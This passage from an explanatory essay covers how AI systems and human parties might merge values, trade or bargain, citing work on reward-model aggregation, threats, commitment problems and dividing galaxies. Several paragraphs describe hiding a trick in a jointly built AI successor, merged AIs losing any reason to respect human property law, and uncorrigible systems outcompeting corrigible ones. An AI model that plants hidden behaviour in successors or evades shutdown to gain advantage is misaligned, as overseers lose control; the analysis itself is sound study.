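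*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a simple agent that follows the rule. It moves around a small grid with two kinds of goal square, one for each principal. Principal 1 believes every move succeeds, while principal 2 believes the ground is icy and one move in five goes astray. On ground with no ice, the agent set off towards principal 2's goal. Each successful move slightly favoured principal 1's view, and eight in a row multiplied the ratio of the weights by about six. The agent then turned round and headed for principal 1's goal.

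On icy ground, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given that a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and, under this rule, could never recover. An overconfident party can therefore lose all its weight after one unexpected event.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal's expectations would change as the agent acted. On the solid ground, principal 2 expected to do well until the agent turned round, and then its expectations fell sharply. They point out that such a party may be tempted to end the cooperation. A bargain that both sides welcomed at the start may need strong enforcement later.

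### Values that matter only together

A sum can also lose something that neither party has reason to defend. In an example from an online forum, two people each want a future that is both happy and free from boredom. They give 100 points to a future with both, 10 to one that is happy but boring, and 0 to any unhappy future. Each builds an AI system that gets these values partly wrong. One system cares only about happiness, and the other only about avoiding boredom. The two systems then merge with equal weights.

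| Future | Original values | Merged function |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and interesting | 100 | 100 |
| Happy but boring | 10 | 50 |
| Unhappy but interesting | 0 | 50 |
| Unhappy and boring | 0 | 0 |

If making worlds both happy and interesting takes no extra resources, the merged agent will choose the same future as the original person. If it takes many more, their choices can differ. Suppose the agent can create many worlds and values each one separately. It will make happy and interesting worlds only if each takes less than twice the resources of a world with just one of the two qualities. A person with the original values would be willing to use up to ten times the resources of a happy but boring world. If the better worlds take three times the resources, the merged agent fills the future with worlds that the original person would consider nearly worthless.

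Trading wouldn't solve this. If the two systems kept their separate goals and half the resources each, one would make happy, boring worlds and the other would make miserable, interesting ones. Neither would want to join in making worlds with both qualities, because each such world takes three times the resources, so both systems would end up with fewer worlds they valued. Neither system inherited the original view that the two qualities matter together. A merger is still better than letting one system win outright, because the winner would ignore the other quality.

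A merger can preserve more when it has more parties and their values overlap more. In another example from the same discussion, a good future needs happiness, excitement, company and meaning, and is worth nothing if any of them is missing. One of five AI systems gets this right, and each of the other four leaves out a different requirement. If they merge with equal weights, a future with all four gets 100 points and a future with any three gets only 20, because four of the five systems reject it. The merged agent would use up to five times as many resources to get the complete version. How much a merger loses therefore depends heavily on whether the parties have made the same mistakes or different ones.

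### Agents with no utility function to merge

So far, every party has had a utility function that it could write as a formula. A neural network AI may not have one. Its goals may be mixed up with everything else it has learned, and its choices may not fit any single utility function. If they don't, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it.

One reply is that the systems could jointly build a successor and give it their resources without writing down their goals. If each could find the part of its network that judges outcomes, the successor could maximize a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. The systems would still have to understand those parts well enough to put their outputs on a common scale, since the raw numbers are no more comparable than the scores of the two groups. The reply is less convincing if a system can't separate its goals from the rest of its network. Defenders of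 the idea suggest that systems with separable goals might outcompete the others because they could merge, but that assumes merging brings a large advantage.

Parties can also bargain without utility numbers. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a mediator needs to know only each party's favourite outcome and the direction in which that party would most like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can work out this direction by suggesting small changes and asking whether the party likes them. The mediator then adjusts the proposal, giving more weight to parties that are further from their favourite outcome.

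Suppose two parties must choose a point on a line from 0 to 1. One wants 0 and the other wants 1. If each party's loss grows with the square of its distance from its favourite point, Nash's rule picks the middle. If the first party's loss grows with the fourth power instead, Nash's rule picks about 0.6, even though both parties still rank the points as before. The method of Gupta and colleagues picks the middle in both cases. That makes it harder to manipulate by reporting distorted numbers, but unlike Nash's rule, it ignores how strongly each party feels. It also needs a measure of the distance between outcomes, which is easy to define on a line but much less obvious for whole societies, so the problem of choosing a scale returns in another form. The proof that the method converges assumes smooth, bowl-shaped losses, and an AI system's goals may not fit that assumption.

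### What happens when developers combine people's preferences

Developers already combine many people's preferences in AI systems. They often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's answers. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If a single reward model learns from all these people's choices, it becomes a rough merged utility function for them.

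*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example that closely matches the division of one unit of resources. If 60% of the people who compare answers prefer direct ones and 40% prefer careful caveats, training a model on the average will push it toward direct answers rather than toward including caveats in 40% of its answers. Training usually also penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, which softens this effect.

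*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly this can go for minorities. In DSP, one of its two datasets, it assigned each user one of five preference types. Two majority types made up 60% and 25% of users, and three minority types made up 5% each. It then tested how often different reward models could predict which of two answers a user would prefer. Guessing would be right half the time.

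| Reward model | Minority choices predicted | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Model that also knows who the user is | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Same, with extra weight on minority data | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Same, with further training on minority data only | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The single model did worse than guessing for minority users, because it had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to people who often wanted the opposite. Further training on minority data shifted the problem to the majority, for whom the model became no better than guessing.

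PAFO, the researchers' own method, first trains specialist models for the majority and the minorities. It then trains one model to imitate the right specialist for each user, including how strongly that specialist prefers one answer to the other. The final model receives the user's identity and some of their earlier choices, but it doesn't need to be given the user's group. On the other dataset, PAFO's accuracy was 75.0% for the minority and 91.1% for the majority, up from 56.7% and 87.9% with the single model.

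Most of the improvement on DSP came from telling the model who the user was, although two other personalization methods that Zhao and colleagues tested barely helped the minority. The groups were also partly artificial, and predicting what people prefer is only one step towards giving it to them. Still, the comparison suggests that a single network can represent conflicting preferences if it doesn't have to blend them. PAFO can give the same answer a high score for one user and a low score for another, which makes it more like a set of separate owners than the manager of the territory. This works well for a chatbot that can answer each person differently, but it would not help two groups decide whether to mine a mountain.

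When everyone has to share one model, the rule for combining preferences matters more. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained small language models to match the survey answers of several groups at once, such as people in different countries. They compared three rules. One maximized the average of the groups' rewards, another maximized the reward of the worst-off group, and their own gave more weight to groups the model had served poorly so far. For example, two groups with past scores of 0.8 and 0.7 out of 1 would get weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. Their rule improved the match for the worst-off group by up to 28% compared with averaging. In most tests it also had a better overall match than maximizing the worst-off group's reward, though it did worse in one test of the smallest model.

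These weights move in the opposite direction from Critch's. His rule gives more weight to the party that predicted better and can eventually leave the other with almost no influence, while the rule of Srewa and colleagues keeps adjusting the model in favour of whoever is losing out. Parties who wanted to preserve every set of values might prefer the second kind of rule, although those who disagreed about the facts would have to give up some of what they expected to gain by betting.

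*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that rules that protect groups usually need those groups to be stable and clearly defined, and people's preferences may not divide them into such groups.

Lotteries work better for a language model than for the single unit of resources, because the model answers many questions and can draw again each time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes systems that keep several reward models and sample from them instead of averaging. Over many uses, this preserves the variety of preferences in the population. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar result in theory for a model that repeatedly retrains on its own selected outputs. If each round of selection uses a reward function drawn at random from a fixed mixture, each preference's share of the outputs approaches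 its chance of being drawn, as long as the preferences favour clearly different outputs. With chances of 60% and 40%, the model would end up producing about 60% *a* and 40% *b*, whereas a weighted sum would produce only *a*. The paper interprets this as a weighted form of Nash bargaining, which would divide the unit of resources in the same way.

Developers can also merge language models themselves by averaging the parameters, the billions of numbers that make up a model, of two models that learned from different people's preferences. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, the merged model often scores better than either original on overall measures of what people prefer. But a good overall score can hide poor results for a minority. The single reward model that Zhao and colleagues tested predicted about 72% of all choices correctly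 but got more than two thirds of the minority's choices wrong.

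## When agents would sign a contract and when they would merge

A party needs a strong reason to merge if it knows the merged agent might end up ignoring its values. Dai's reason is that, for AI systems, merging may use fewer resources than trading.

### Dai's argument for merging

Dai begins with two companies that could both gain by working together. If they trade, they have to bargain over each deal and enforce each contract, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the new company's owners depend on managers and staff who have their own aims, so the owners have to keep supervising them and accept some waste. Economists call this an agency cost, and it lasts as long as the company does.

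AI systems that trade would have the same costs as companies that trade. But two AI systems could merge by building a third, designed to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and handing it everything they own and know. If it worked as intended, it would have no separate aims, so no one would need to supervise it. Its makers would need to check it only once, during construction, and Dai thinks that would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Since merging would have costs only at the start rather than with every deal, Dai suggests that any society of AI systems may choose to merge into a single agent.

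Some minds might be able to rewrite their goals but not to merge in this way. Dai thinks a group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, as long as a third party they trusted checked that each had done so. After enough rounds, only two groups might remain, with no third party to check the last step, and the process could stop there. Two AI systems that build their successor together don't have this problem, because both can inspect it as they build it.

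But inspection may be harder than Dai expected. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to look legitimate to expert judges while secretly accepting fake warheads. The winning program changed the number of bytes it compared, so an object with hardly any nuclear material passed as a weapon. If one party could hide a similar trick in a joint successor, that party could end up with everything. Assadi adds that if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no more transparent to them than people's brains are to people.

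Power could also become concentrated without any merger of values. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai imagines a company whose workers are all AI systems loyal to its chief executive. Companies tend to stop growing when people with different aims become too hard to coordinate, so this one could grow much larger. A country might likewise put its whole economy under copies of one AI, and other countries might have to do the same or fall behind. This would not require anyone to write down a utility function, and the AI would act only on the values of the person or small group it obeyed.

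### Shared law as an alternative

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people worry too much about whether future robots will have the right values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would look for low prices, people they liked and a law that protected their property, rather than study surveys of its citizens' beliefs. Similarly, if very capable robots settled disputes with one another under the same law they used with people, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they hardly understood. Hanson admits that values matter a little, since people dislike newcomers who crowd their favourite hiking trails. But he thinks people shouldn't much care what robots want as long as the robots get it by trading.

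On this view, agents with very different values can coexist without blending them. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AI systems able to merge would not need law to prevent conflict among themselves. They would then have no reason of their own to keep the law that protects people.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* assumes that a powerful agent will take someone's property if the property, minus what the agent loses by stealing it, is worth more to the agent than anything the owner would produce with it. One such loss is the damage to a legal system that the thief also relies on. Robbing people is therefore risky for AI systems that need property rights to deal with one another, but merged systems would not face that loss. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson accepts that everyone else could always agree to break the law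 against some small group. To keep the peace with uploads, people whose minds run on computers, he advises letting them live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everybody else. He also doubts that AI systems will merge, and *Why not wait on AI risk* quotes him calling it quite implausible that all such systems would naturally combine.

Dai's 2019 post draws a second conclusion, about AI safety. Some researchers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI would have trouble merging with one that nobody could shut down, since the successor can't both have an off switch and lack one. Two corrigible systems would have a similar problem if different people controlled their switches. If merging brings a large advantage, systems that people can control might lose out to those they can't.

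### Where contracts match a merger

One reply to Dai draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued, in Assadi's summary, that rational parties should always be able to find an efficient bargain if bargaining has no costs. As the last section explained, every efficient plan maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. So a society of agents who traded without friction would look from the outside like one merged agent, just as the two groups and the manager produced the same map of the territory. Merging would then be only one way to save on transaction costs, and nobody would need to merge if AI made contracts cheap and reliable enough.

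The equivalence holds for contracts that cover everything that might happen, but real contracts leave some possibilities out. Suppose that after the two groups have swapped tracts, someone finds copper under eight of the mountain tracts. Mining a tract would give the city group 3 points and cost the wilderness group the 1.5 points it gets from keeping the tract wild. A manager who weighted the two groups equally would mine all eight. The city group would rise from 75 points to 99, and the wilderness group would fall to 63.

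If the wilderness group owned the mountains, it would want at least 12 points in return for the eight tracts. The city group has only coastal land to offer, so it would have to give up 24 coastal tracts, which are worth 36 points to it, for copper worth only 24. So the copper stays in the ground, and both groups stay at 75. Both results are Pareto-efficient, but a party that has only a weight in a formula can't refuse an offer as an owner can. The groups could have copied the manager's decision with a clause about copper, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

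The two arrangements also respond differently when values change. Under a contract, if the wilderness group's grandchildren come to prefer skylines, they can build on their own mountains. After a merger, the manager would keep the mountains wild even though the group no longer wanted that, unless its makers had told it to follow the groups' values as they changed. But a merger is more stable when power shifts. A city group that becomes much stronger may break a contract and demand better terms, whereas after a complete merger neither group has any power of its own. A group that regrets a trade still has its land and can stop trading, but one that regrets a merger has already given up the resources it would need to leave.

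Ownership also affects how much effort people make in the first place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, study a company with a headquarters and two local managers, whose contracts can't cover every contingency. In a chain of cafés, a manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she still benefits if talks with headquarters fail. On the other hand, headquarters can make the cafés work together. In the model, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

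λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times as much a manager's effort adds when one owner directs both cafés instead of one, and α is the share of that effort's value the manager could get without headquarters. If she could get 20% of it alone, the condition holds only if joint direction makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

This calculation assumes that headquarters can make good use of both cafés. If it can't, because only the manager knows her customers and that knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership works better in the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn much of this knowledge into data that headquarters can own and process, which would favour central control. Everyone in their model wants more output, so it has no conflict of values. But if they are right, AI could make central control more efficient while also making contracts cheaper, so cheaper contracts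 wouldn't necessarily lead to a world of independent traders.

### Why secrets can prevent a good deal

Coase's argument assumes that there are no transaction costs, but bargaining can fail just because each side knows something the other doesn't. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies one seller and one buyer bargaining over one object. Each knows how much they value the object themselves, but only the range of values the other might place on it. If the two ranges overlap, either side may refuse to take part, and no outsider pays a subsidy, then no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Smarter negotiators don't help, because the result covers every possible procedure.

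Suppose a buyer and a seller could each value an object at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. They name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Each does best to shade their price a little in their own favor. A seller who values the object at $40 will ask for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 will offer about $48, so they miss a sale that would have produced a gain of $20. Sales happen in this game only when the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. This rules out about 44% of the sales that would help both sides, but only about 16% of the possible gains, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can achieve more of the possible gains in this example.

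This is because both sides would report their true values in this example only if the procedure gave each of them, on average, the whole gain from trade. Together they would receive twice what the trade produces, so someone else would have to cover the difference, which averages about $17 each time such a pair meets.

The problem is smaller in some settings. According to Gresik and Satterthwaite's *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, the loss under the best procedures shrinks as the number of traders grows. A market with a million AI agents might therefore lose very little to private information, while two superpowers, or the last two AI systems in Dai's story, could lose much more. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that traders value money the same however rich they are, and find that efficient trade is possible if private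 information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly.

Parties who merge still face this problem, because each can exaggerate when they negotiate the weights, but they have to solve it only once. When they commit may matter more than whether they merge. The impossibility result applies to people who already know what the object is worth to them when they decide whether to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier procedures by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that are efficient without a subsidy but leave some people expecting to lose once they know their own values. Parties who signed up before they knew what they would want could use such a procedure, in either a long-term contract or a merger. Some of them would later want to leave, so the agreement would have to be binding.

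### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even if both sides know everything relevant, they may be unable to trust each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. He finds two convincing explanations. One is that states have secrets about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about both. The other is that they may be unable to promise credibly to keep a deal. For example, a rising power might offer concessions to a declining one to avoid a war now, but the declining power has no guarantee that the concessions will continue once the rising power is stronger.

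Dai gives an example of the second problem. Countries A and B both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead, give A the victory on nine of the ten numbers, and save $1 trillion each. Without enforcement, A has no reason to accept a losing roll, because it can still start the war with the same 90% chance of winning. B's chance of ending up under A's control would then be 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99, so B does better to fight at once. B could instead surrender in return for a payment that reflects its 10% chance of winning, but A could take the payment back once it was in control.

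Fearon considered a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can sit on. He found it less convincing, because states can add other issues to the deal or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Drawing lots, for example, settles who gets the throne only if the loser accepts the result.

AI could help with both of Fearon's problems. Assadi suggests that cryptography might let a state prove it could survive a nuclear attack and strike back without revealing where its weapons are. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could show how determined a leader is. To make promises more credible, states could place large sums in escrow, as some scholars have proposed for environmental agreements. They might also build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own. But better technology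 could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it is far too early to be confident that the gains in transparency will outweigh this.

The treaty bots also weaken Dai's argument. If two parties can jointly build an AI and be sure that it will maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, they can probably build one that only enforces their contracts. Both AIs would need much the same inspection, but the enforcer would let the parties keep their own values. It would still need enough force to stop either party from cheating, it couldn't make them agree about anything their contracts left out, and anyone who corrupted it would gain a great deal. Someone who corrupted a merged successor would probably gain even more, because it would control everything.

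Developers may face this choice before their AI systems do. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each system did what its developers wanted. The developers could prevent this by building separate but compatible systems or a single joint system. Torges thinks the joint system looks better from an altruistic point of view but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

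### When one side can threaten the other

In an ordinary trade, each side offers something the other wants, and if they don't agree, neither gains or loses anything. Someone making a threat offers only to refrain from doing harm. *Convergence and Compromise*, which Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill wrote for Forethought, gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

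A threat can also distort a deal that looks like an ordinary compromise. In the territory, each group could expect 50 points without an agreement, and Nash's rule gives each of them 75. Suppose the city group commits to poisoning rivers if talks fail, which would not lower its own score, and the wilderness group would rate that outcome at −30. Nash's rule now moves ten mountain tracts to the city group, giving it 80 points and the wilderness group 60. The wilderness group loses 15 points even though the threat is never carried out. The same threat could win the city group more weight in a merger.

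Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats that someone carries out. Suppose 2% of all resources go into executed threats, and a unit of resources can do 50 times as much harm as another unit can do good. The remaining 98% produces 98 points of good and the threats produce 100 points of harm, so the world contains slightly more harm than good. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones. Others limit how much good things can add to the world's value but not how much bad things can subtract. On views like these, a small number of executed threats could cancel all the gains from trade. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

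The numbers in that example are invented, and nobody knows how common such threats would be. Rational parties would rarely need to carry out a threat if both knew exactly what the other would do, but private information and overconfidence can make threats fail, just as they can cause wars. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem in depth and that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They still think people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. They aren't sure that all sides would agree to the obvious remedy, a law against threats, or that such a law would last.

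Another proposal is to change the target of threats. Bob could give his bargaining AI a surrogate goal, which is a strong dislike of something harmless, such as the deletion of a certain worthless file. If his AI would concede as much to save the file as to protect the animals, Alice can threaten the file instead. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she deletes the file and no animal suffers.

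This works only if Alice has no reason to prefer the original threat. Bob's AI has to give in to threats against the file exactly as often as it would have given in to threats against the animals. If it gives in less often, Alice will go back to threatening the animals, and if it gives in more often, she will have a reason to make more threats. She also has to believe that the new dislike is real, which is hard to show if nobody can read an AI's goals. A surrogate goal makes the outcome less terrible when a threat is carried out, but it does nothing to stop extortion when Bob gives in.

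Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. The people on both sides let their AI delegates bargain as they would have anyway, but agree in advance to replace the worst outcomes with less harmful ones. Countries A and B could tell their delegates to negotiate as before and, if talks broke down, to simulate the war and give the real territory to the simulated winner. Each side would have the same chance of victory as in a real war and would save $1 trillion. The improvement is "safe" because each side can know that the change won't hurt it without predicting how the negotiations will go.

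The loser of the simulation would still have to accept the result, so this remedy needs the same enforcement as the ten-sided die. The delegates would also have to negotiate as carefully as if the war were real, but they might let talks break down more often if they knew that a breakdown would do no damage. Where several improvements are possible, the two sides may prefer different ones and would then have to bargain over which to choose.

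A full merger would end threats between its members, because they would no longer have separate goals. It wouldn't stop threats from outsiders, or threats that members made against one another while negotiating the terms.

### Sharing power before anyone has won

Some bargains are possible only while the parties don't know who will be stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) presents a hypothetical in which the United States and China are approaching an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Each has an even chance of gaining complete dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, but they could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

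The essay assumes that both have logarithmic utility, so they value every tenfold increase in resources equally. In base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0. An even chance of each is worth 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain. So each side should accept any guaranteed share above 100, and the deal offers each of them 5,000. After both have received the 100 they need, they have a surplus of 9,800 units to divide.

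The surplus from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. If the stronger side's chance of winning is *p*, it needs at least 10^(4*p*) units to prefer a deal, and the weaker side needs at least 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 2.5 | about 6,000 |
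| 95% | about 6,300 | about 1.6 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 1.1 | about 900 |

Both sides would accept an even split until the stronger one's chance of winning reached about 92%. After that, only lopsided deals would work.

Waiting to sign reduces the surplus on average, whatever the current odds. If the current estimate is fair, a side with a 20% chance is as likely to see its odds worsen as improve by the same amount. When the stronger side's chance is 80%, the surplus is about 8,400. If that chance then moves to 70% or 90% with equal probability, the surplus becomes about 9,350 or 6,000, an average of about 7,700. If the two sides always divided the surplus evenly, the stronger side would still prefer to wait, because its bargaining position would improve on average. The weaker side could offer it a larger share to sign now, leaving both better off than if they waited.

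These results depend heavily on the powers having logarithmic values. Two powers with linear values would each value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an even split. An early agreement to share power therefore suits states that mainly want to be safe and prosperous, but appeals much less to anyone who wants as many galaxies as possible.

Another reason Forethought favours such deals is that they would leave power with agents who hold at least two different value systems. This would allow those agents to trade later and would protect against one ruler imposing bad values on everyone.

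The main difficulty is enforcement, because a state that has just gained complete dominance has nothing to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems of this kind create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one state develops superintelligence.

Forethought considers several ways to make the two powers keep a deal. They could grow in step, so that neither ever got far enough ahead to win by cheating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used a related idea, limiting defences against nuclear weapons so that each side would remain vulnerable and be less tempted to attack. But growing in step works only if each power can see what the other is doing, and a state might be able to build a decisive technology in secret. Each power could also install AI systems that would punish its own government for breaking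 the deal, though the other power would have to make sure that they worked.

The powers could go further by building a joint military force under AI systems that neither controlled, or by combining some of their functions, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Such arrangements blur the line between a contract and a merger, because two states that share an army and a currency can still have different values, but neither could easily leave. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not.

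The case for waiting is that people may sign away the future before they understand it. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. States could make a similar mistake with resources in space that nobody yet knows how to use. They might also learn from better AI advice that they had been wrong about what they valued.

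For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing and limiting the share of their future resources they can commit, perhaps to 10%. The parties could also let a future AI cancel a deal if it judged that they had made a serious mistake, given what they could have known at the time. Cancelling a deal just because one side was unlucky would defeat its purpose.

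Two states could instead agree to share resources for 20 years and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent would turn out to be. But if one state is far stronger by the time the two renegotiate, it can set the new terms. Both would know this from the start, so they might spend the 20 years racing for the stronger position.

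## How much trade is worth in models of the far future

How attractive the two rival states found an early agreement depended on whether their values were diminishing or linear, and this difference matters even more if the parties are dividing galaxies. The essays that work this out use models with guessed inputs, since nobody knows what people or AI systems will want in the far future, and most of the numbers only illustrate how a mechanism works. But the models help show which kinds of values would make trade worth a lot, and how much variety would remain afterwards.

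### Dividing the galaxies

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought, one group takes the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Some invented numbers show why both would be happy with this. Suppose there are 1,000 other galaxies. The first group gets 95 of its 100 points from the whole Milky Way and 5 from all the others. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally, so the Milky Way is worth about 0.1 points to them. If each group starts with a half share in every galaxy, each has 50 points. After they swap shares, the first group has 95 and the utilitarians have 99.9.

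The swap works even if the utilitarians are much weaker. If they hold a tenth of every galaxy, they start with 10 points and the majority starts with 90. Their tenth of the Milky Way is worth 9.5 points to the majority, which would lose only 4.5 points by giving up its share of all the other galaxies. The swap therefore raises the majority from 90 points to 95 and the utilitarians from 10 to 99.9. If the utilitarians held only 1% of every galaxy, their share of the Milky Way wouldn't be enough to trade for all the distant galaxies, but they could still end up with as much as a fifth of them.

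Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate trades like this with a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have suggested a similar division between people and digital minds, which could get far more wellbeing than people from the same resources. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a world with huge numbers of such minds would produce far more than one without them, so both sides might accept a deal that gave people only a small share. For example, if total output grew a thousandfold, a 1% share would be ten times what people had before.

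Parties can also trade because they want different kinds of things. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect several such differences to survive even in a very advanced society. Some groups might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some might care especially about our own solar system. Some might want resources soon, perhaps to help people already alive, while others don't mind waiting. And some might avoid risks that others would accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. But differing beliefs, another common reason for trade, might fade. If everyone has superintelligent advice, they may agree about what is likely to happen, and would then have fewer reasons to make bets like the one Alice and Bob made over the cake.

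Moving goods between galaxies might cost more than making them locally, so MacAskill (2025), in the *Better Futures* series, mostly pictures the bargaining as happening before anyone has settled much of space. The parties would be trading claims to places nobody had reached yet.

Differences in patience could produce very lopsided trades. Someone who values a benefit 1% less for each year of delay would trade about 23,000 units of resources a thousand years from now for one unit today. Patient people could therefore buy most of the distant future's resources from impatient ones, and both groups would be happy with the trade.

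Forethought expects something similar to happen to people with diminishing values. They would rather have safe resources near Earth than distant galaxies that might be occupied, so they would probably sell most of their distant claims to people with linear values. The sellers would get what they wanted, and nobody would have to change their mind. But people with patient, linear values would then own nearly all the galaxies, and apart from a few places near Earth, the universe might look much as it would if they had won a war against everyone else.

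### When both sides always want more

Trade is much less promising if both sides have linear values and want the same resources. If each side holds half the galaxies, and all galaxies are alike, one side can gain a galaxy only if the other loses one it values just as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think parties like these are especially unlikely to find a deal that helps both.

Having similar values can make this worse. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common, but neither would accept worship that honoured both gods. Either could more easily make a deal with Claudia, for instance by building a temple in a forest and leaving the trees alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "narcissism of small differences". In the territory, two groups of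 city builders who disagreed only about architecture would both have wanted the coast.

How much this matters depends on how many people end up with linear values. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, think many groups might, because sufficiently rich people will already have satisfied their other wants. Someone with a small budget spends it on food and shelter, which soon bring diminishing returns. With a billion times as much money, the same person will spend nearly all of it on whatever they can always use more of. The timing of a bargain could therefore matter a great deal. If people divided up space now, many might settle for comfort and safety, but they might be much harder to satisfy once they had both.

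There are also philosophical arguments for linear values. Forethought points out that on many other views, the value of helping people today depends on how many happy people already exist in distant galaxies or existed in the distant past, which seems odd. Even if the total value of the universe has diminishing returns, one civilisation may be able to add only a tiny amount to it. Diminishing returns barely show over so small a range, so that civilisation would value its own contributions almost linearly. But these arguments would persuade only people who care about the good of the universe as a whole, and someone could reject them without making any obvious mistake.

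Linear values can also be selfish. A person might want to collect as many galaxies as possible or build ever more shrines to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away only about $50 billion, so great wealth doesn't seem to turn people into altruists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists would be ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would still make up only one in a hundred people with linear values. They would then have to rely on trade in the case where it seems to achieve least. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this, along with threats, among the main obstacles to a very good future. MacAskill still considers trade and compromise the most likely way to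 reach such a future, but he guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5 to 10% as good as it could be.

### Sharing one use of resources

Two parties with linear values can still gain if they find a hybrid good. Suppose they have equal shares of a uniform stock of resources, and each would score 1 if the whole stock went to its own favourite use. If each devotes its half to its own favourite, both score 0.5. If they instead devote the whole stock to a shared use that is 80% as good as each party's favourite, both score 0.8.

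A perfect hybrid couldn't give either party more than 1, so two equal parties can at most double what they would have had separately. If each party finds the shared use less than half as good as its favourite, both do better using their resources separately.

A weaker party can gain by a larger multiple. Suppose party 1 owns 90% of the resources. Without a deal, the parties score 0.9 and 0.1. Party 1 won't put everything into the hybrid, because that would cut its score to 0.8. But if half the resources go to the hybrid and half to party 1's favourite use, party 1 still scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, while party 2 scores 0.4, four times as much as before. If they put slightly less into the hybrid, party 1 would gain too. The combined score still can't more than double, since it starts at 1 and can't exceed 2.

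If *N* equal parties all switch to one shared use, and each values it at a fraction *m* of its own favourite, each party's score is multiplied by

*N* × *m*

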